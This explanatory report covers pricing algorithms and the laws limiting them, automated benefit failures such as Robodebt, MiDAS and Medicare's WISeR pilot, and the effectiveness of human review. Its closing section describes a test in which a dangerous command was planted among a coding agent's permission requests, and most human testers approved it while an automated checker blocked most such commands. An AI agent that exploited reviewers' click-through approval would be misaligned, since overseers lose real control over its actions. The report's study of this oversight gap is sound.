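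During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty units than similar buildings without it. This supports the industry's defense. AAMD, a landlords' association in Denver, argues in *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing* that the programs recommend price cuts when units sit vacant. But buildings with the software also had higher rents and more vacancies in neighborhoods where more buildings used the same program. Faster responses to the market would not produce that combination, though rising local costs might.

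Calder-Wang and Kim therefore built a model of how tenants choose apartments and used it to test two explanations of the rents. The data fit better if users of the same program maximized their joint profit than if each maximized its own. The difference came to $25 a month per apartment, less than 2 percent of a $1,500 rent. Across about 4.2 million apartments, that is roughly $1.3 billion a year. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by White House economists, put the cost at about $70 a month but did not subtract any benefit from more responsive rents.

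Both estimates depend on assumptions about landlords' costs and tenants' choices, and neither team observed any coordination by the software. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooled information can change rents even if every landlord still competes. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, writing for PYMNTS, suggest the effect is small because nearly full buildings can't take many of each other's tenants, so their owners have little to gain from coordinating.

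### Different prices for different people

*Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes surveillance pricing as a result of companies collecting ever more personal data. Documented cases are fewer than the political attention suggests. In one, the news outlet ProPublica found in 2015 that the Princeton Review charged different prices for the same online tutoring based on the customer's ZIP code. Asians were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price, though the company didn't use ethnicity to set prices.

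A more recent case shows how hard it is to prove that a seller uses personal data to set prices. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which more than 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23 percent higher than others did. Instacart said that it had varied prices at random, without using personal data, and soon ended the tests. The Federal Trade Commission had reported in January 2025 that pricing firms sold tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, but it did not report what anyone had paid because of them.

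The biggest fear is that a company will work out the most each person would pay and charge that amount. Delta Air Lines, which uses an AI pricing tool, told senators in 2025 that it did not use personal data to set individual fares.

Whether personal prices hurt buyers depends on what the seller would otherwise charge. Suppose headphones cost a store $40, Ann would pay up to $100, and Ben up to $60. With one price, the store earns the most by charging $100 and selling only to Ann. With personal prices, it can also sell to Ben for $60, and Ann is no worse off. But if Ben would pay up to $75, the best single price is $75, and both of them buy. Personal prices would then make Ann pay $25 more, while Ben would still pay $75.

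In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra tested personal prices with business customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. More than 60 percent benefited, but customers as a whole lost, and the company's expected profit rose by 19 percent compared with the best single price. In a case like this, a ban on personal prices would therefore probably help buyers overall but raise the price for most of them. It could also hurt poorer customers if they are the ones getting discounts.

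### Which limits have become law

Antitrust law mostly targets agreements, so in most countries two shops break no law if their pricing programs independently settle on high prices. Competitors may even be able to use the same software legally. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing program, because each hotel had bought it independently and remained free to ignore its recommendations.

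RealPage was easier to challenge because it used competitors' confidential data. The Justice Department sued in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, to train its models on such data only when it is at least a year old, and to accept a monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Calder-Wang and Kim noted in February 2026 that cases by state attorneys general were continuing, as were cases against RealPage's competitor Yardi.

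| Limit | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of prices set with personal data | New York State | Took effect in November 2025 after a judge dismissed retailers' challenge |
| Ban on software that coordinates rents | New York State | Took effect in December 2025; RealPage sued to block it |
| Ban on rent-setting algorithms | Colorado | The governor vetoed it in May 2025 |
| Limits on shared pricing algorithms (AB 325) | California | Took effect in January 2026 |
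| Ban on surveillance pricing | New Jersey | The governor signed it in July 2026 |
| Ban on surveillance pricing | New York State | The legislature sent it to the governor in June 2026 |
| Ban on surveillance pricing | New York City | The city council passed it in November 2026 |
| Federal bill against algorithmic collusion | US Congress | Senators introduced it in 2024, but it has not passed |

San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence have also banned rent-setting algorithms, according to the University of Florida. California's AB 325 covers every industry, but only when a business uses a shared algorithm as part of an agreement or pressures another business to adopt the algorithm's prices. The law also makes antitrust lawsuits easier to start.

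New York's disclosure law requires sellers to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Shoppers learn that a company used their data, but not whether they are paying more or less than anyone else. New Jersey's law goes further for groceries by forbidding prices based on personal data, including data from cameras and sensors in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the law also places a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels. The labels let stores change prices quickly, but everyone in the aisle sees the same price, so the moratorium does little against surveillance pricing.

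New York would become the third state to ban surveillance pricing if the governor signs the bill (Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*), and New York City is the second city with a ban (Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). In California, supporters were still trying to get a similar bill to the governor in August 2026, shortly before the session ended (CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*).

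No published study seems to have measured how any of these laws has affected prices, and most of the laws are about a year old or less. The effect on rents would be the easiest to study, by comparing buildings on either side of a city or state border. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right, a rent ban should save tenants about $25 a month in normal times, but tenants could pay more in a recession if landlords went back to cutting rents more slowly.

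### Why pricing laws came first

Bills on what software may decide about workers and shoppers have mostly stalled, while laws on algorithmic pricing have passed within a few years. One reason is the cost of living. A politician who opposes high rents and grocery prices can respond to both voters' money worries and their distrust of AI. Another reason is that few people see a benefit from the algorithms. Ten million people signed up for Muse and might object to losing it, but tenants get nothing visible from RealPage, and people who pay less because of surveillance pricing usually don't know it.

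Opponents could also use existing laws. Antitrust law lets private plaintiffs claim three times their losses, which gave lawyers a reason to sue RealPage soon after ProPublica reported on its software in October 2022. By June 2023 there were more than 20 such lawsuits. States and cities have long regulated landlords and shops, so they could act without Congress.

The laws are also narrow, covering software that competitors share or prices based on personal data and leaving most automated pricing alone. That probably helped them pass, but they largely miss the collusion in the experiments. Two shops that each use a language model to set prices, with no agreement or personal data, would break none of the laws in the table. The Justice Department already expects firms to understand their pricing software. One of its officials, Daniel Glad, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it'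 is not compliance." Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager.

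## What happened when governments automated decisions about benefits and care?

During the 2010s, Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan automated parts of their benefit systems and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, who couldn't apply to another government for benefits instead. Australia used a formula, Michigan a set of fixed rules, and the Netherlands a statistical model that picked people for checks, so none of the three systems was an AI agent in the present sense. Inquiries, audits and courts have since established what went wrong, which makes these the best-documented cases of governments automating decisions about entitlements.

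### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, bases each fortnight's benefits on what a person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began using tax records to look for past overpayments, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Those records typically showed only what an employer had paid someone over a year. If the person didn't supply payslips, Centrelink's software spread that total evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and treated the average as actual income.

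Suppose Sam earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. Sam had no income while on the benefit, so the payments were correct and Sam owes nothing. But the software averages the A$26,000 in Sam's tax record over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been only A$100, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. Averaging is accurate for people whose income is steady all year, but few of them need unemployment benefits for part of it.

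Before Robodebt, staff had sometimes averaged incomes, but they had also asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, people had to find payslips that could be five years old, and the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In its 2015 budget, the government expected a package of welfare compliance measures, including Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

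In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In early 2017 people who had received debt notices started a campaign called #NotMyDebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and criticized how Centrelink treated people, but did not challenge the scheme's legality. The Royal Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

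Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases from March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The rulings were unpublished and applied only to the individual case, so Centrelink could cancel one person's debt and keep sending the same letter to everyone else. Legal aid lawyers took the issue to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government worker, and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

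According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in welfare debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, canceled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Officials had chosen an unlawful method and kept using it after warnings. The software did the arithmetic correctly, and automation let officials apply the method to far more people than caseworkers could have reached.

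### The Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Parents also have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the authority took back the entire year's allowance from parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share. A mother who received €12,000 and could document €900 of her €1,000 share had to repay all €12,000, rather than an amount in proportion to the missing €100.

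From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefits, and it sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged its use unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff could not see why a case had scored highly, so they had no way to tell a reasonable suspicion from a biased one.

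The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on about 230 families whose allowances the authority had stopped while investigating one childminding agency, and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, the authority's legal adviser, had reached the same conclusion in a memo that March, but her superiors set it aside and it became public only in 2020. Parents who sued usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) blamed parliament, ministers, officials and judges. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000 and debt relief.

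The software partly determined which families were harmed, but it had little to do with how severe the harm was. Many of the families came under suspicion without any score from the model, because human fraud investigators had targeted their childcare provider. An unbiased model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a mother would still have owed €12,000 over a missing €100.

### Michigan's fraud findings

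The software itself did the most damage in Michigan. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency started using a $47 million system called MiDAS, which compared what workers had reported with employers' records. When the two differed, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account that the worker had stopped checking after finding a job. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system issued a fraud finding with no person involved. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period that included weeks in which the worker had earned nothing.

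Michigan law set the penalty for fraud at up to four times the overpayment. A worker accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. The fund that receives these penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

Lawyers at a University of Michigan clinic noticed a surge of baseless fraud cases and complained to the federal government in 2015. The United Auto Workers union helped bring a lawsuit that April. Individual workers had trouble objecting because many learned of the fraud finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The state's Auditor General reported in 2016 that the agency had also left about nine in ten calls to its help line unanswered.

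The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its earlier findings. The computer had made about 40,000 of them alone, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,600, of which 44 percent were wrong, bringing the total to roughly 44,000 wrong findings. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the staff prevented. The state refunded about $21 million, then fought a class action for years, first arguing that the workers had sued too late. It settled for another $20 million in 2022, after the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the workers to seek damages.

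Of the four systems, which were given different degrees of control, MiDAS was the closest to unsupervised. Its designers programmed it to treat a missing reply as proof of intent to defraud, an inference a competent caseworker would not have made. But state officials accepted that design, and legislators had set the penalty.

### Medicare pays contractors for refusals

The United States is now running a larger experiment in health care. Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, had rarely required prior authorization, or approval before treatment. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, started a six-year prior authorization pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as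 steroid injections for back pain. About 207,500 people in those states had at least one of these services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF.

A doctor who wants to give an injection can send the patient's records to a private contractor in advance. The contractor compares them with Medicare's existing coverage criteria, with or without AI, and approves or declines the request. The doctor can instead treat the patient first and have the contractor review the bill before Medicare pays, but then risks not being paid. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, but software can approve a request on its own. Outsiders know little about the software, including its training and accuracy.

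Contractors earn money when they refuse requests. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency pays the contractor a share of the service's average regional cost for each qualifying refusal. The contractor bears the cost of its reviews and earns nothing for an approval. As safeguards, CMS pays a contractor at most once per patient for each service, however often the doctor reapplies, and the contractor loses the payment if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. CMS also audits decisions and cuts the pay of contractors that are slow or inaccurate.

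These cuts are small. In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) released about 1,000 pages of the pilot's records, for which it had sued. They include a guide that lists the reduction for low quality scores as 5 to 10 percent. If a refusal would earn a contractor $100, careless work would still earn it at least $90. Losing the payment after an appeal is a stronger deterrent, but only if patients appeal. Patients or their doctors contest about one refusal in ten in private Medicare plans and win eight times out of ten, according to figures Senator Ron Wyden gave in the Congressional Record (2026). At those rates, a contractor that refused 100 requests would lose its payment for eight of them. WISeR contractors would probably lose more, because doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, which is easier than appealing. Wyden's figures do not mean that most refusals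 are wrong, since people tend to appeal the ones they expect to win.

### Backlogs and a missing portal

CMS was warning contractors within weeks of the launch. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes its letters to four of the six, which became public in October through the same lawsuit. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon, some for 23 days, although Genzeon had three days to make an initial decision. In Arizona, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. CMS also questioned Virtix Health, in Washington, about its "denial patterns" and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, in Ohio, whose online portal was still not working on February 5, a month after it was supposed to open. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule and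 said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

Innovaccer had warned CMS before the launch that its software was not ready. Because CMS would not postpone the start, the company proposed approving every request automatically until the software was ready, EFF reports. Doctors in Ohio were still complaining in March 2026 that patients in pain had waited weeks for an answer, although automatic approval should have cost the government money rather than delayed care. Sixteen hospitals in Washington told their association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks, for procedures they used to complete in about two. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February the clinic told him that he now needed approval,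 and he had to come back about a month later.

Delay is easier to prove than wrongful refusal. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, contractors approved 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after human review, compared with 92 percent in private Medicare plans nationally. AASM, the professional body for sleep medicine, says those figures come from a *Washington Post* analysis that EFF cited in its complaint. But CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and if it was right, the refusal rate should be higher.

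The best evidence so far comes from researchers at Minnesota and Brown, who used electronic health records to compare use of the targeted services in the six states with use in the rest of the country from 2024 to June 2026. Steroid injections for back pain fell 15 percent below the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20 percent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include and then postponed did not decline, which is good evidence that the approval requirement caused the drop. For injections, the effect shrank from 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second. Doctors may have learned what paperwork the contractors want, in which case much of the early drop came from the paperwork rather than from rejecting bad requests. The study doesn't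 show whether the patients who went without the services needed them.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the WISeR pilot to Congress before it took effect. CMS had argued that WISeR was only guidance and left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the contractors, because the companies that pay Medicare's bills must follow the contractors' decisions. It also noted that the contractors' pay could affect those decisions. GAO did not examine whether any refusal had been wrong.

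### The case for the pilot, and the votes on it

Senator Mike Crapo, a Republican, made the official case on the Senate floor in July. Medicare pays for each service, which rewards doctors for doing more, and some of them cheat. He cited the rise in Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which are used to treat chronic wounds, from $256 million in 2019 to $10 billion in 2024. He argued that checking claims before payment could have caught this early. He also said that a board-certified clinician makes the final decision whenever a problem arises. Prior authorization can also protect patients, since unnecessary operations carry risks.

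The waste on skin substitutes was real, but prior authorization is an odd remedy for it because the main problem was price. KFF found that the average price of a treatment had risen by 820 percent over those years, while use rose by 84 percent. CMS addressed the price directly by setting a national rate, also starting January 1, 2026, and expects this to cut spending on these products by nearly 90 percent. In 2024, Medicare spent about $2 billion nationwide on all the other services in the pilot, hardly more than in 2019. If the six states account for a fifth of that, a drop of 15 to 20 percent would save roughly $60 million to $80 million a year before CMS pays the contractors. The savings could be much larger if CMS adds services. A planning document that EFF obtained lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances as possibilities.

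Opposition to the pilot has crossed party lines. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted to block its funding in September 2025, but Congress left the provision out of the final law. The committee tried again on June 9, 2026, adopting an amendment that would stop CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or similar programs, according to Nelson Mullins' *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The amendment passed by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

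GAO's decision let Democrats force a recorded vote on repealing the pilot. On July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal, with every Republican who voted opposed and every Democrat and independent in favor. Some Republicans may have been willing to drop the pilot quietly in a spending bill but unwilling to rebuke their president in public. The House bill later stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running. As Hanson reports, that law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so opponents will soon have a better chance of ending the pilot.

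### Human delays and automatic payments

The alternative to software is often a slow and overworked office. GAO reported in 2020 that about 110,000 Americans died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a decision on their disability appeals. Many would have died anyway, but they spent their last months not knowing whether they would receive benefits. People also make payment errors. Caseworkers still make most SNAP decisions, and the program's payment error rate is above 10 percent.

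Britain had a scandal because officials didn't follow up on many of their software's alerts. The government pays an allowance to people who care for a disabled relative, as long as they earn less than a set amount. A computer system flagged carers who earned more than the limit, but for years staff looked into only about half of the alerts. Carers who could have lost a week's allowance instead built up debts of thousands of pounds, and by 2024 more than 130,000 carers owed about £250 million in total. An automatic text message after the first alert would have prevented many of these debts.

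Other governments have used automation to give benefits to people who hadn't applied. In 2016 Portugal began matching tax, welfare and energy records to give poor households a discount on electricity, and the number receiving it rose from roughly 150,000 to more than 700,000. In 2010 Louisiana used its food-benefit records to enroll more than 10,000 children in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, without an application. *Case Study of Louisiana's Express Lane Eligibility* (Dorn, Wilkinson and Benatar, 2012) found that monthly enrollment fell by more than half when the state later required parents to tick a box first.

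The largest example is the first round of US pandemic payments in 2020. The tax agency sent about 160 million payments within two months, most of them to people who had not filled in a new form. GAO found that nearly 1.1 million payments, totaling about $1.4 billion, went to people who had died. These made up less than 1 percent of all payments, and taxpayers bore the loss rather than families waiting for money.

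### When nobody replies

The clearest difference between the failures and the successes is what happened when a person did nothing.

| Program | Who had to find the evidence | What happened if the person did nothing | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The recipient | A debt based on average income | Recover money |
| Dutch childcare allowance | The parent | Loss of the whole year's allowance | Stop fraud |
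| MiDAS | The worker | A fraud finding and a penalty | Find fraud and cut costs |
| WISeR | The doctor | No payment for the treatment | Cut unnecessary spending |
| Portugal's energy discount | The government | A lower bill | Reach eligible households |
| Louisiana's Medicaid enrollment | The government | A health insurance card in the mail | Reach eligible children |

People fail to reply for many reasons, such as moving house, being ill or not understanding the letter, and few of these are related to whether they qualify. A system that treats a missing reply as an answer will therefore make many mistakes, and the program's rules determine who bears the loss. The successful programs had an easier task, though. Giving an electricity discount to a household slightly too rich to qualify costs little, whereas a state that never asked anyone for proof would lose money to fraud.

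In 2007 Indiana began replacing local caseworkers with call centers and online forms, county by county, so researchers could compare counties that had switched with those that hadn't. Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023) found that a year after the switch, enrollment was 15 percent lower in food benefits and 4 percent lower in Medicaid. Much of the drop came from people who didn't complete the new process. This fits the explanation that automation hurts people when it shifts work onto them, even if no software denies them benefits.

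Reversing a decision quickly limits the damage. In 2023, 30 states found that their Medicaid renewal systems had checked whole households instead of each person, so children lost coverage because a parent hadn't returned a form. The federal government ordered the states to stop, and nearly 500,000 people got their coverage back. Robodebt's victims waited years for the same kind of correction. Money can be refunded with interest, but Bill Curry's month of extra pain can't be undone, which is a reason to be stricter about delay in health care than in most benefit programs.

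The Medicaid error also shows that automation can go wrong without a savings target. A target seems to change how officials respond to complaints. The Australian government had already counted Robodebt's savings in its budget, so admitting the mistake would have left the budget short. Louisiana had no such reason to defend its errors. But inquiries rarely look at programs that work, so nobody knows how often automated benefit systems fail, with or without a target.

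Today's AI agents could fix some of what went wrong. An agent could read Sam's payslips or phone the employer, which would avoid averaging. It could also send out far more demands for proof at almost no cost, and the agency would choose between these uses. For WISeR, CMS could measure how much the payment method affects refusals by paying some contractors a flat fee per review and comparing them with contractors who earn a share of the savings.

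## Does requiring human approval protect people?

Medicare's pilot lets software approve a treatment but requires a clinician to review each refusal. Legislators and campaigners propose human approval more often than any other limit on AI, and it fits polls in which people say they want AI to assist while a person decides. How much it protects people depends on what the reviewer has to do and how many other cases are waiting.

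### What the laws require

| Law | Applies from | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | May 2018 | Take part in the decision or, where an exception allows full automation, reconsider it on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits | Monitor the system, with the ability to overrule or stop it |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | February 2026 | Reconsider an automated decision on request |
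| California's SB 1120 | January 2025 | Decide every refusal of care on medical grounds, as a qualified clinician |
| Georgia's SB 444 | January 2027 | Review every refusal of care, with a clinical peer taking part |

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them, as a loan refusal does. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. An obvious way around the rule is to have an employee approve automated decisions without reviewing them.

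The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had turned down a woman after getting negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but kept its weighting secret, and argued that lenders made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The judges thus looked at what determined the outcome, regardless of who formally made the decision. They didn't define "strongly", so a bank that follows the score in 70 percent of cases can't be sure whether the ruling applies.

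The AI Act mostly concerns how companies design their systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each loan or job rejection. It requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

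For uses such as hiring and essential services, these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the "digital omnibus" amendments, which the EU adopted that summer, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments also softened a duty to train staff, so companies now only have to support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for focusing on AI suppliers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias.

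Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since February 5, 2026, organizations may fully automate most important decisions, although restrictions remain on using sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations that do so must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

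An organization that wants to stay outside these rules has to show that a person really takes part. Under the data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a trained reviewer with authority to change the outcome must consider the relevant facts before the decision takes effect. The reviewer must do this in every case, so spot checks don't count. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organizations apply this standard inconsistently.

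The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that member governments appeared to have dropped the change from their first draft. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026 but could not start final talks until the European Parliament had settled its own. The existing article therefore still applies.

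American states have concentrated on health insurance. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes laws that let insurers use AI to speed up approvals but not to make the final decision that care is unnecessary. Georgia's law also bars AI from overriding the clinical peer's judgment, though it doesn't require insurers to tell patients they used AI.

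### Seventy-two seconds a case

None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a review. Suppose a benefits agency's software drafts 8,000 decisions a day, and a careful check takes six minutes. One reviewer can handle 80 cases in an eight-hour day, so the agency needs 100 reviewers. If it has 20, the time for each case is

$$\frac{20 \times 8 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{8{,}000 \text{ cases}} = 72 \text{ seconds}$$

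If the 20 reviewers insisted on six minutes per case, they would finish 1,600 cases a day and leave 6,400 waiting. Their manager would probably ask them to speed up. Agreeing with the software takes one click, while disagreeing means opening the file and writing down reasons. A reviewer who is short of time will therefore mostly agree, and the review can become a formality even if nobody intended it to.

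Whether hiring 80 more people is worth the money depends on how much a typical error costs a family. Suppose that a reviewer costs $400 a day, that 2 percent of the drafts are wrong, and that six-minute checks would catch 60 percent of the errors and 72-second checks 15 percent. The larger staff would catch 96 errors a day instead of 24, for an extra $32,000, or about $440 per additional error. That is worth paying if a typical error costs a family $5,000, but not if it costs them $30. Because the agency pays the reviewers while families bear the cost of errors, the agency has a reason to hire too few.

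A cheaper solution is to review only refusals. If one draft in five is a refusal, 20 reviewers can give each one the full six minutes while the software approves the rest. The American insurance laws take this approach. Wrongful approvals go unchecked, but the program pays for them instead of the applicant.

### Three hundred thousand refusals

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, using a system that let them do so without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", according to Becker's report *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. One medical director refused roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, ProPublica reported. At six minutes each, those would have taken about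 three years of full-time work. Many states already required a doctor to review such refusals, and regulators said they expected the doctor to examine the patient's records.

Cigna said it used the technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, and called a lawsuit over the practice "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. If the only question is whether a diagnosis code matches a procedure code, a computer can answer it correctly in much less than a second. The 1.2-second reviews therefore don't show that the refusals were wrong, only that doctors can sign them without exercising the judgment the law requires.

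### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

More time would help only if reviewers used it to find errors. The most influential critique of human oversight, legal and technology scholar Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's mistakes and biases.

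Human approval can fail partly because correcting errors takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they already viewed AI favorably. An algorithm's score can also distort people's judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people read files on criminal defendants awaiting trial. Under some conditions, seeing an algorithm's risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

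Other studies found that people ignore machines' advice too often. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point and from the general public made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, or switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, which fits research on algorithm aversion. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations for a while, then gradually returned to their old habits.

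Reviewers who often overrule the software can make decisions worse. Suppose the software gets 50 out of 1,000 cases wrong. If reviewers correct 20 of those errors but also overturn 30 of the 950 correct decisions, the number of wrong decisions rises to 60. How often reviewers overrule the software is therefore a poor test of whether they protect anyone, and an agency has to check whether the reversals were correct.

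Green's conclusion may also be too pessimistic about professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias were of that kind. This is reassuring about a hospital specialist who reads one scan at a time, but less so about Cigna's medical directors, who were also experts.

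### Clicking through an agent's requests

When an AI agent asks permission for each step, its user has to review each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how well users do this. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers supervise its programming agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

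People caught only six commands that the checker missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Adding a human gave almost no extra protection when the request looked like any other and the tester had already approved dozens.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. People protecting their own files or money would probably be more careful, so the low catch rate probably overstates the problem. Still, users approve 97 percent of requests in real use, though most of those requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people aren't reading them.

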